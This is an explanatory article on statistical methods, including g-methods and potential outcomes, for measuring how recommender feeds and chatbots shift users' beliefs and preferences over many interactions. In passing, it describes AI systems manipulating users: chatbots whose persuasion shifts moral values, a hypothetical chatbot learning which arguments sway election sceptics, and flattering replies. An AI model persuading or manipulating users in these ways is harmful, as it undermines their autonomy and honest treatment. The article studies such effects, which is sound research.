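# Measuring how AI systems change users' beliefs and preferences over repeated use

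## Beliefs, preferences and the feedback between user and system

Recommenders select and order content for each user, as in a social media feed or the home page of a streaming service. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) attribute about 80% of Netflix viewing to recommendations, out of some 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Assistants are chatbots built on language models, which people use for questions, tasks or conversation. Both kinds of system respond to what a user does, and the user responds to what the system shows or says. Researchers in statistics, political science, economics and computer science try to measure how months of this exchange change what people believe and want.

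Suppose a user named Dana sees a few clips about immigration in her video feed one week and clicks on some of them. The next week the feed shows her more, and she clicks on more. By the sixth week, such clips make up half the feed. Over the six weeks, her support for tighter borders rises from 5.0 to 6.5 on a survey scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means strong support. The measurement problem is to determine how much of that 1.5-point change the feed caused.

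It is fairly easy to document how a feed responds to its user. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran automated accounts that rewatched and liked every video matching an assigned interest (gaming, food or both) and followed its creator. The share of matching videos usually jumped within the first 200 videos, and over whole runs it was 67% for gaming and 52% for food. Because the bots' interests were fixed in advance, the audit could not measure how videos change a user's interests, which is harder to do.

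### Two comparisons that fail

Subtracting Dana's first survey answer from her last does not isolate the feed's effect, because the difference also reflects everything else that happened in those six weeks, including an election campaign, the television news and arguments with her brother. Comparing people who watch many political clips with people who watch few does not isolate it either, because those people probably differed before they watched anything.

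Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly over the period, but participants who spent more time per day with the chatbot ended up lonelier than those who spent less, even after adjusting for how lonely they had been at the start. Neither result isolates an effect of using a chatbot. Everyone in the trial had one, so the fall could reflect holidays or the season, as the researchers point out. They randomised the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages from 1 to almost 28 minutes, and someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it.

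Comparing exposed and unexposed users without randomization can greatly overstate the effect of exposure. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used a Facebook experiment that randomly hid some of the feed stories announcing that a friend had shared a link. Seeing the story made a user 6.8 times as likely to share the link. When they instead compared users who saw such stories with users who had not seen them for reasons unrelated to the experiment, the ratio was 28.5. Friends have similar tastes, so a person whose friends post articles from a newspaper is often someone who would have posted them anyway. Adjusting for age and gender still left an overestimate of 231%. Adding a count of how often the user had shared links from the same site in the previous six months cut it to 31%. This is encouraging for studies that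 rely on usage logs, but the outcome here was sharing, and Facebook had a record of past sharing, whereas few platforms have a comparable record of their users' past beliefs.

### What there is to measure

"Dana's views moved" could mean several things, including a change in her beliefs or in her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief, in the usual philosophical sense, as taking something to be true. Dana may believe that more people crossed the border this year than last. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) calls a preference a subjective comparative evaluation. Dana may prefer one candidate to a rival, or political clips to cooking videos. A preference can't be false in the way a belief can, though Dana may regret it or fail to get what she prefers.

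A stated attitude is the evaluation a person reports when asked, like Dana's 6.5. (Philosophers use "attitude" more widely, for beliefs and desires alike.) A behaviour is something a person does, such as clicking, following an account or typing a question. Researchers can record stated attitudes and behaviours, but they have to infer beliefs and preferences from them, and the inference can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges morally wrong and kept quiet about it. Neither a survey nor a log of that person's conduct would have revealed the belief.

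Whether a study finds an effect can also depend on what it measures. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that some users' opinions on policy and current events changed after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, but their party identification did not. A survey that measured only party identification would have missed the change in opinions.

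### Why a click is a poor measure of a preference

Platforms mostly infer users' preferences from their behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. Recommender engineers often work as if he was right, but there are two separate reasons to think that clicks are misleading evidence of what users prefer.

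People sometimes do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model gives the user an impulsive part and a reflective part. With probability *p*, an item appeals to impulse and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Sessions get longer when *q* rises, because the content is worth more of the user's time, but they can also get longer when *p* rises, because the content is harder to put down. Session lengths alone can't distinguish the two cases, so even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can make them worse off by trying to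 lengthen sessions.

Researchers describe a gap between revealed preferences (what behaviour suggests people want) and stated preferences (what people say they want). For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American adults who engaged with low-quality posts while saying they wanted reliable ones. They chose participants who showed the gap, so the interviews help explain it but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

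The other reason, which matters more for measuring change, is that people can only click on clips the feed shows them. Suppose Dana always clicks on one in four of the political clips she sees. If the feed goes from showing her four a day to showing her forty, her daily clicks rise from one to ten even though her preference hasn't changed. A title's position also affects whether people choose it. Aridor and colleagues' model of viewers' choices adds a fixed bonus to the appeal of whichever title the system recommends, because a recommendation saves people the trouble of searching, so a play reflects both the viewer's taste and the bonus.

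A system that learns from such data can keep confirming its first guess. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender offers both of them a drama. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more drama and ends up treating their tastes as identical. Offering them both a science-fiction film would have revealed the difference. The viewers may not know their own tastes either. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) notes that people often have to try things to find out what they value, and shows that a narrow run of experiences can keep them from ever finding out.

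### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The effect of the personalised feed on Dana is the difference between what statisticians call two potential outcomes: the attitude she would report after six weeks of that feed, and the attitude she would report after six weeks of an alternative, such as a feed that shows posts from accounts she follows in chronological order. If these are 6.5 and 6.2, the effect is 0.3 points, and the other 1.2 points of her change would have happened with the chronological feed too. Dana lives through only one of the two, so the other outcome is always missing. The effect also depends on the alternative, and a comparison with no feed at all could give a different figure.

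Group averages can stand in for the missing number if the groups are alike to begin with. If they differ because something influences both what people see and how they turn out, the comparison is confounded. For example, a feed's political enthusiasts might average 7 on the border scale and watch for an hour a day, while its other users average 5 and watch for ten minutes. Heavy users would then score two points higher than light users even if the feed had no effect.

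Randomisation removes this selection bias. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, both groups will have about equal numbers of enthusiasts and of people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to record. Among the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited for their experiment, those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older than the rest and more likely to have been to college (63% against 56%). Comparing the two feeds' existing users would have mixed the effects of the feeds with these differences. The researchers instead paid participants to use a feed picked at random.

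About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The main estimates are intention-to-treat effects, which compare everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, regardless of which feed they used. These estimates understate a feed's effect on the people who use it. For example, if a feed moves each person who uses it by 0.3 points, 85 people in 100 comply and the other 15 are unaffected, the intention-to-treat effect is about 0.26. Excluding those 15 would be worse, because people who ignore instructions may differ from people who follow them, which would reintroduce confounding.

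Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on the border scale have an SD of 2.5 points, a shift of 0.3 points is 0.12 SD. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on their overall index of policy and news opinions among people they moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

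Randomly assigning users to different assistants does not randomize the conversations they have. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe a hypothetical trial that assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot and then measures their faith in democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned the rude one. The therapist calms it down within a few messages, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Comparing the two assigned groups is still valid, but comparing rude conversations with polite ones is not, because each person's character helped to produce the conversation and probably affects the outcome as well.

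### The loop as a causal diagram

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to what it affects. Let E1 and E2 be what the feed shows Dana in weeks one and two, C1 and C2 her clicks in those weeks, and V0, V1 and V2 her views at the start, after week one and after week two. The arrows are these:

- V0 → C1 and E1 → C1. Her clicks depend on what she already thinks and on what is there to click.
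- V0 → V1, E1 → V1 and C1 → V1. Her views carry over from before, and the headlines she scrolls past and the clips she opens may change them.
- E1 → E2 and C1 → E2. The system picks the second week's clips from its record of the first.
- V1 → C2, E2 → C2, V1 → V2, E2 → V2 and C2 → V2. The first week's pattern repeats, starting from views that the first week may have altered.

Outside events such as an election add arrows into V1 and V2, and also into E2 because they change which clips exist. If the system is an assistant, Dana's messages replace the clicks and the assistant's replies replace the clips, and one turn of the loop can take seconds.

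Krauth and colleagues draw a similar diagram, with ratings instead of clicks, but treat the user's true preferences as constant, so arrows lead out of them and none lead in. That is a reasonable simplification for engineers who want better predictions, but it leaves out the system's effect on preferences, which researchers need to measure if they want to know whether the system changes people. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025) criticizes earlier work for paying little attention to this effect.

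There is experimental evidence that users' behaviour affects what they later see. In the X trial, people whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts. As a result, their chronological feeds, which show only posts from accounts they follow, came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This arrow also complicates the statistics. Dana's first-week clicks, C1, are partly a result of the first week's feed, and they influence both the second week's feed and Dana's later views. Statisticians call such a variable a time-varying confounder. If an analyst compares only users with equal numbers of clicks in week one, the comparison misses the part of the first week's effect that came through those clicks. If the analyst ignores the clicks, the second week's feed looks more persuasive than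 it is, because some users were shown that feed after clicking on views they already leaned toward. Ordinary adjustment cannot avoid both errors at once, so statisticians developed the g-methods.

### Why many exposures differ from one

Suppose an experiment establishes that one day of political clips moves Dana by 0.02 points. That result is compatible with thirty-day totals that differ by a factor of thirteen, depending on how the daily shifts accumulate. If they add up, the total is 0.6 points. If a fifth of the accumulated shift fades each day, the total levels off at 0.1. If the clips contain no new arguments after ten days, it stops at 0.2. If each day's clips lead her to seek out more, so that every daily shift is 5% larger than the one before, it reaches 1.3.

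*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites work in which repeated exposure pushes people towards extreme opinions, and a psychological theory in which opinions drift back to a baseline once exposure drops. It also models users who notice this influence and deliberately ignore some recommendations. The spacing of interactions may matter as much as their number. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation with a chatbot may be curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may be a warning sign. Users' goals also change over months, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

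Removing an exposure does not necessarily undo its effects. In the X trial, turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but turning it off for people who already had it did not change their opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this at least partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on. They add that the two groups had chosen different feeds before the trial and may have been different kinds of people.

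## Defining the effect of a system over many interactions

To measure how months of using a feed changed Dana, we need to compare entire sequences of exposure rather than single clips. Statisticians developed methods for such comparisons to study factory workers and patients, whose exposures also changed over time in response to how they were doing.

### Treatment regimes

Much of the theory comes from James Robins, a physician who testified in workers' compensation cases. In *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount that Robins regularly had to say whether chemicals at work had probably caused someone's illness or death. When he took biostatistics classes, he learned that most biostatisticians accepted only randomised trials as evidence of causation, but nobody could ethically assign workers to breathe toxic chemicals.

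In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, Robins (1986) reanalysed deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. Workers in poor health tend to quit, which ends their exposure, so the most exposed workers are those who stayed healthy enough to keep working. This can make arsenic look safer than it is. Quitting is a time-varying confounder, like Dana's clicks, so ordinary adjustment does not solve the problem. Robins instead treated the data as if they came from a trial in which each worker was assigned a protocol (a plan for treatment over time), but the record of who got which had been lost. Comparing mortality between protocols, he found that arsenic increased deaths overall and from lung cancer, an effect the standard methods had missed.

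Leaving an app can play the same role as quitting a job. If political clips drive some people away, the users with the most exposure are those who tolerated them.

*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) defines a dynamic treatment regime as a list of decision rules, one per time interval, for adjusting treatment to a person's changing condition. The paper's example is Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders and drug use in children with behavioural problems. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning. Families that scored 8 or less got 16 home visits the next semester, those with 9 to 16 got 8, and those with 17 or more got 4. The team thought too many visits might make families dependent, stigmatise them or cause them to drop out, so it did not give every family 16.

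A feed fits this definition, with Dana's record of clicks in place of the family's score and the next batch of clips in place of the visits. Murphy mentions regimes whose treatment is information, which health researchers call "tailored communications". The definition doesn't depend on the goal, so it applies even though those regimes are meant to improve people's health and a feed may be designed to maximise watch time, changing beliefs only as a by-product.

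*A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) formally defines each rule as a function that takes a person's recorded history and returns one specific treatment. This definition needs to be extended for recommenders and assistants, which often choose their outputs partly at random. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) allows for this with random strategies, which return a probability for each treatment. It also distinguishes static strategies, which ignore how the person is doing (such as "treat every other month"), from dynamic ones (such as "start treatment when the immune-cell count falls").

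Computer scientists arrived at nearly the same concept and called it a policy. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper about recommending for long-term engagement, defines a policy as a possibly randomised rule that chooses recommendations from the history available to the system. For assistants, Fresh and Shin write the policy as a series of rules π = (π₀, π₁, …, π_T). Each rule turns the conversation so far into a message, or into a probability for each possible message. The company's instructions to the model, the model's fine-tuning and its randomness setting all help determine these rules. A large language model has a policy even though nobody can write down its rules.

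### The cumulative effect

Let Y(π) be the attitude a user would report on some fixed date if policy π had chosen everything the system showed her until then. Let Y(π₀) be the attitude she would report on the same date under a comparison policy π₀. The cumulative effect is the difference between the averages over all users:

E[Y(π)] − E[Y(π₀)]

The definition fixes the date but not the number of sessions, so if π makes people open the app twice as often, the extra sessions are part of its effect. The definition also averages over people, so a feed that moves half its users up by a point and the other half down by a point has a cumulative effect of zero. A researcher who cares about polarisation should compare how spread out attitudes are under the two policies, as well as the averages.

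A small example shows how the cumulative effect differs from other quantities that people might call "the effect of the feed". Suppose a feed can show a user either political clips or cooking clips each week. Half the users click on political clips whenever they see them, and each week of these clips raises their support for tighter borders by 0.4 points. The other half find political clips tiresome, and each week of them lowers their support by 0.1 points. Cooking clips change nobody's views. Policy π shows everyone political clips in week one. In week two, it shows political clips to those who clicked and cooking clips to the rest. After two weeks, support has risen by 0.8 points among the clickers and fallen by 0.1 points among the others, an average rise of 0.35 points.

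| Comparison | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Policy π instead of cooking in both weeks | 0.35 |
| Politics for everyone in both weeks, instead of cooking in both | 0.30 |
| Politics for everyone in week two only, instead of cooking in both | 0.15 |
| Policy π instead of no feed, if people would otherwise watch television news that raises support by 0.10 | 0.25 |

The policy has a larger effect than any fixed sequence of clips because it stops showing political clips to people who react against them. An experiment that gave everyone the same playlist would therefore miss part of the effect of personalisation.

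The effect of a single output is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies what happens afterwards. Suppose a researcher replaces the political clips in week one with cooking clips. If users still see the week-two clips they would have seen without the replacement, average support ends up 0.15 points lower. If the policy instead selects the week-two clips based on what users clicked in week one, nobody gets political clips in week two either, because nobody has clicked on any, and average support ends up 0.35 points lower.

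The effect of having access to a system depends on what people would do without it, and includes changes that every version of the system produces. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found that participants in all its experimental groups felt closer to the chatbot over successive sessions and considered it increasingly competent and useful. Using the chatbot may well have caused this, but comparing two versions that produce the same rise gives an effect of zero. Detecting the effect of use would require a group that used the chatbot less or started later.

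Hernán and Robins conclude that a treatment that varies over time has no single causal effect. Each pair of strategies defines its own effect. If a system chooses between two options each day for thirty days, there are more than a billion possible fixed sequences, not counting rules that respond to the user. Which comparison matters when someone alleges manipulation is a moral question that statistics can't settle.

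### What random assignment identifies in a conversation

Statisticians say that a study design identifies an effect if data from an unlimited number of participants would reveal its size. Fresh and Shin apply this test to conversations. They separate several things a researcher might mean by the effect of a conversation, and show that randomly assigning people to chatbots identifies only some of them. In their imagined trial of a civil and a rude chatbot, the questions look like this:

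| Causal object | Question | Does randomly assigning the chatbot identify the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned condition | What does being assigned the rude chatbot do? | Yes |
| Policy | What does running the rude chatbot's rules throughout the conversation do? | Yes, if the assignment fixes the policy and the policy stays the same |
| Opening message | What does starting with an insult do? | Only if the trial randomises the opening message itself |
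| Single later message | What would an insult at turn five do, after the same four turns? | No |
| Realised feature | What does a hostile conversation do, compared with a polite one? | No |
| Whole conversation | What does this exact exchange do, compared with that one? | No |

In practice, the assigned condition is often just the policy, but it can also include something else, such as a scripted opening insult.

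The effect of hostility is harder to study than the effect of the chatbot, because whether a conversation turns hostile also depends on the user. A therapist might calm a rude chatbot down, while a troll might trade insults with it. Suppose a trial recruits 200 people like the therapist and 200 like the troll, and assigns half of each group to a rude chatbot and half to a polite one. On a ten-point scale, the therapists' faith in democratic institutions starts at an average of 7 and the trolls' at 3. A hostile conversation lowers anyone's faith by 1 point. The therapists keep every conversation polite, but the trolls' conversations turn hostile whenever the chatbot is rude.

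| | Civil chatbot | Rude chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 therapists in each group | Polite, faith 7 | Polite, faith 7 |
| 100 trolls in each group | Polite, faith 3 | Hostile, faith 2 |
| Average faith | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Comparing the two columns correctly shows that the rude chatbot lowers faith by half a point on average. If the researcher instead sorts the transcripts by tone, people who had hostile conversations average 2 and people who had polite ones average about 5.7. This gap of 3.7 points is almost four times the true effect of hostility, and recruiting more people would not correct the error, because only trolls had hostile conversations and trolls had little faith to begin with.

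Fresh and Shin describe a partial remedy, which uses the random assignment of chatbots to estimate the effect of hostility. The rude chatbot raised the share of hostile conversations from 0 to 50% and lowered average faith by 0.5 points. Dividing 0.5 by 50% gives 1 point, the true effect. However, this estimate applies only to people like the troll, whose conversations the assignment changed. It doesn't show how hostility would affect the therapists, whose conversations never became hostile. It also assumes that the rude chatbot affects faith only by making conversations hostile, and that it makes nobody's conversation more polite. The first assumption is doubtful, because a rude chatbot probably also produces shorter conversations and weaker arguments.

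Measuring the effects of single messages raises further problems. The assistant's message at turn five depends on what the user wrote at turn four, so users who receive different messages already differed before receiving them. The same words can also mean different things in different conversations. In Fresh and Shin's example, an assistant tells the user that it understands their concern about democratic institutions, which may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one. Randomising individual messages mid-conversation removes the confounding at that turn, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a feature such as rudeness, because a rude message may also be more emotional or less informative than a polite one.

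Many worries about long-term use concern cumulative exposure to some feature, such as the number of flattering replies a person reads over a month. Fresh and Shin call this dosage. If exposure to the feature is confounded, the cumulative total is confounded too. Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial found a link between heavier use and worse outcomes, but participants chose how many minutes to spend. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the trial's updated report found no significant effects for the conditions that the researchers randomised.

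### From one session to twenty

Most experiments on assistants measure the effect of one or a few conversations, and scaling up that effect doesn't reliably give the effect of many. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and warns that even subtle effects can add up to large changes as billions of people come to rely on chatbots. That is possible, but the total depends on how much of each shift lasts, as with Dana's daily clips.

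Suppose each session moves an attitude by 0.02 SD, and a share *r* of the shift accumulated so far survives to the next session. The total after *n* sessions is then

0.02 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹)

If *r* is below 1, the total can never exceed 0.02 / (1 − *r*).

| Share surviving (*r*) | After 1 session | After 5 | After 20 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.40 SD | None |
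| 0.9 | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 0.5 | 0.02 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |

A shift of 0.40 SD would be large for a political attitude and one of 0.04 SD would be hard to detect, yet a single-session experiment gives 0.02 SD in every row. A follow-up survey just before the next session was due could in principle distinguish the rows, because the remaining shift would be 0.020, 0.018 or 0.010 SD. But distinguishing 0.020 from 0.018 with a simple comparison of group averages would take millions of participants, while distinguishing 0.40 from 0.18 after twenty sessions would take a few hundred. Following a modest number of people for longer can therefore reveal more about accumulation than a very large study of one conversation.

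The total shift also depends on the time between sessions, because *r* is the share of a shift that survives from one session to the next, however long the gap. If 90% of a shift survives each day, about 48% survives a week. Twenty daily sessions would then leave a shift of 0.18 SD, while twenty weekly sessions would leave about 0.04 SD.

All these figures hold only if effects add up, every session has the same effect as the first, shifts fade at a constant rate, and neither the user nor the system adapts. But users may tire of an argument or grow wary of it, and systems may keep only the arguments that work. If either adapts, researchers can't calculate the cumulative effect by multiplying single-session effects, because the policy and the user together determine which sessions happen. They have to keep people on each policy for the whole period, or apply g-methods to records of what users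 saw and did.

### When the system learns from everyone

So far π has been a fixed rule. A feed that shows Dana more politics after she clicks on politics is still following the same rule, since her clicks are one of its inputs. The same is true of an assistant that remembers her earlier chats. But companies also retrain their models on data from many users, which changes the rule. The feed may respond to the same history differently in June than it did in March, partly because of what other people clicked on in between.

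An AI system that learns from its users during a trial breaks an assumption that Murphy and Wang and Tom both make, that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that learns from its conversations which arguments work on people who are sceptical about elections, then uses those arguments on later participants. The later participants' treatment depends on the earlier conversations, so the trial no longer measures the effect of any fixed policy. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the model during the trial, but the estimate is then for a version that the company may replace within weeks.

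Two effects that would otherwise be equal also differ when a system learns across users. *Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference under Shared-State Interference* (2025) defines the average direct effect as the difference the treatment makes to one randomly chosen person while the rule for assigning treatment to everyone else stays the same. The global average treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. If Dana switches to a new feed while millions of others stay on the old one, the resulting change in her views is a direct effect. If the company launches the new feed for everyone, the creators she follows may start making different videos, her friends' views may shift, and the recommender will train on different data, all of which could also affect her views.

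Suppose a share *s* of users has the new feed. It moves those users by 0.10 SD, plus another 0.10 × *s* because creators make more political clips as the feed spreads. Users still on the old feed move by 0.05 × *s*, because their recommender trains partly on the new feed's data. A properly randomised trial with 10% of users on the new feed would measure the difference between the two groups at that share, which is 0.110 − 0.005 = 0.105 SD. Launching the feed for everyone rather than no one would move users by 0.20 SD, nearly twice as much.

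Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, call this gap algorithm adaptation bias in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025). They define it as the effect measured in a partial rollout minus the effect of a full launch, which in the example is 0.105 − 0.20 = −0.095. They expect the bias to favour the existing system in most cases, because when few users have the new system, the content, training data and creators' habits still reflect the old one. A thumbnail redesign showed no significant benefit in tests before launch, but analyses after launch found an improvement in both user segments that received it. Changes to ranking algorithms also looked better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao do not give the sizes of these differences, and other things may have changed between test and launch. The outcomes were also business metrics rather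 than beliefs, so the examples support the mechanism but do not show how much it matters for persuasion.

Users in the two groups of an experiment can affect each other through shared training data, even if they never meet. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how data from users of one algorithm also trains the other, so simply comparing the two groups gives a biased estimate of the effect of switching everyone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers this problem in a field experiment that treated 10% of users. If the treated users' responses alter the shared model, the control users' recommendations shift in the same direction and the measured difference shrinks. The paper therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds, and argues that 10% of users contribute too little of the training data to affect the control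 group much.

That argument holds for contamination of the control group, but not for changes that appear only at scale, such as creators adapting, which are harder to see when the treated group is small. A trial can also either underestimate or overestimate the effect of full deployment. For example, if a persuasive political assistant reached everyone, rival campaigns might respond with their own assistants, and the effect could be smaller than a trial suggested.

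Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on its own group's data, or raising the new version's share in stages and checking whether the estimate grows. Separate training is expensive and leaves each algorithm with less data to learn from, so the versions may perform worse in the trial than they would after launch. Raising the share helps reveal the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example above, a trial with half of users on the new feed would find 0.125 SD, above 0.105 but well below 0.20.

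## How g-methods estimate a cumulative effect

A platform's logs record which clips each user saw and clicked. G-methods (the "g" is short for "generalised") combine such records with a later survey to estimate a cumulative effect. The three methods are the g-formula, inverse probability weighting and g-estimation, all of which originated with Robins. A small example with a known answer shows where ordinary regression goes wrong and how each method avoids the error.

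Suppose 10,000 people use a video feed for two weeks and then rate their support for tighter borders from 0 to 100. Each week, a user is exposed if political clips fill much of the feed and unexposed if only a few appear.

- Half the users have a lasting interest in politics (U = 1), which the platform does not record.
- A coin toss decides who is exposed in week one (A₀ = 1).
- Some users click on a political clip during week one (L = 1). The probability is 0.2, plus 0.4 if the user is interested in politics, plus 0.2 if the user is exposed.
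- In week two the feed exposes 80% of the users who clicked and 20% of those who did not (A₁ = 1).
- A user's final attitude is Y = 50 + 10U + 2A₀ + 3A₁.

Exposure in both weeks rather than neither therefore raises support by 2 + 3 = 5 points. The analyst doesn't know this formula or who is interested in politics, and has to recover the 5-point effect from the other columns of this table. The figures leave out random variation.

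| Week one | Clicked | Week two | Users | Interested (unrecorded) | Mean attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | No | Unexposed | 2,400 | 33% | 53.33 |
| Unexposed | No | Exposed | 600 | 33% | 56.33 |
| Unexposed | Yes | Unexposed | 400 | 75% | 57.50 |
| Unexposed | Yes | Exposed | 1,600 | 75% | 60.50 |
| Exposed | No | Unexposed | 1,600 | 25% | 54.50 |
| Exposed | No | Exposed | 400 | 25% | 57.50 |
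| Exposed | Yes | Unexposed | 600 | 67% | 58.67 |
| Exposed | Yes | Exposed | 2,400 | 67% | 61.67 |

### Why regression fails

The 2,800 users exposed in both weeks average 61.1, and the 2,800 exposed in neither average 53.9. This crude difference of 7.1 points overstates the cumulative effect because of confounding. People interested in politics click more, and clicking leads to exposure in week two, so 61% of the always-exposed users are interested, compared with 39% of the never-exposed users.

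Comparing always-exposed and never-exposed users with the same click behavior underestimates the cumulative effect. Among clickers, the always-exposed average 61.67 and the never-exposed 57.50. Among non-clickers, the averages are 57.50 and 53.33. Both differences are about 4.2 points. A linear regression of attitude on the two exposures and the click gives the same total, with 1.2 points for week one and 3 for week two. The week-two estimate is right, but the true effect of week one is 2 points. The regression reproduces all eight averages in the table exactly, so neither a more flexible model nor more users would correct the error.

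The error arises because a click has two causes, exposure and interest. Someone who clicked on a political clip when the feed contained only a few was probably interested in politics. Someone whose feed was full of them may have clicked just because they were there. Among clickers, 75% of the unexposed users are interested, against 67% of the exposed users. Among non-clickers, the shares are 33% and 25%. Comparing users with equal clicks therefore undoes the balance that the coin toss created between the week-one groups. In each comparison, the share of interested people is 8.3 percentage points lower among the exposed users. Interested people score 10 points higher, so the estimate falls 0.83 points below the true effect of 5. Epidemiologists call a variable like L a collider, because the arrows from two causes meet there.

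Adjusting for a confounder also blocks any effect that passes through it, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. It blocks nothing in the example, because clicking does not itself change attitudes. But suppose clicking raised support by 1 point. Exposure in week one increases the share of users who click from 40% to 60%, so the total effect would be 5.2 points. The regression would still give 4.2.

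These errors can make a harmless exposure look harmful. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV, in which patients can receive treatment twice and those with low immune-cell counts are more likely to receive it the second time. The treatment has no effect on anyone's final health score, but comparing patients treated twice with patients never treated gives a difference of −13.3 points, and comparing only patients with similar cell counts gives −8. All three g-methods give zero.

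More accurate prediction does not solve the problem either. A neural network trained on the feed's logs could perfectly predict the average attitude of every group in the table. If an analyst changed both exposures from "no" to "yes" in its input and left the click unchanged, the prediction would rise by 4.2 points. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem with AI models trained on hospital records in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*. When treatment and a patient's condition influence each other, such models can represent clinicians' behaviour as if it were the biology of the disease.

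### The g-formula

Robins introduced the g-formula in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. For two exposures, with the click in between, it is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σₗ E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L = l, A₁ = a₁] × P(L = l | A₀ = a₀)

The left side is the average attitude if everyone had exposure a₀ in week one and a₁ in week two. To calculate the right side for users who are always exposed:

1. Find the average attitude of always-exposed users, separately for non-clickers (57.50) and clickers (61.67).
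2. Find how common each kind of user is among everyone exposed in week one, whatever happened to them in week two. Non-clickers make up 40% and clickers 60%.
3. Average the attitudes using those shares: 0.4 × 57.50 + 0.6 × 61.67 = 60.

For users who are never exposed, the average is 53.33 among those who did not click and 57.50 among those who did. Among everyone unexposed in week one, 60% did not click and 40% did, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 53.33 + 0.4 × 57.50 = 55. The estimated effect is 60 − 55 = 5 points.

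The g-formula uses the same cell averages as the regression and differs only in how it weights them. On each side, it weights clickers and non-clickers by their shares under that side's week-one exposure. Weighting them equally on both sides would give 4.2 again. The g-formula's weights restore the balance that the coin toss created, because both weighted averages describe a population in which exactly half the people are interested in politics. They also keep any effect that passes through clicking. In the variant where a click raises support by 1 point, the formula gives 60.6 − 55.4 = 5.2.

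The g-formula can also evaluate a policy, such as exposing everyone in week one and only those who clicked in week two. Among people exposed in week one, the average attitude is 54.50 for non-clickers who were unexposed in week two and 61.67 for clickers who were exposed again. The average under the policy is therefore 0.4 × 54.50 + 0.6 × 61.67 = 58.8, which is 3.8 points higher than if no one were ever exposed. If a policy assigns exposure partly by chance, the analyst also weights the averages by the probability of each assignment. For example, if everyone is exposed in week one and the feed then follows its usual 80% and 20% rule, the average attitude is 58.7.

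Over a month of daily exposures, the formula becomes

E[Y(a₀, …, a_K)] = Σ E[Y | all exposures and clicks] × Π P(clicks on day k | earlier exposures and clicks)

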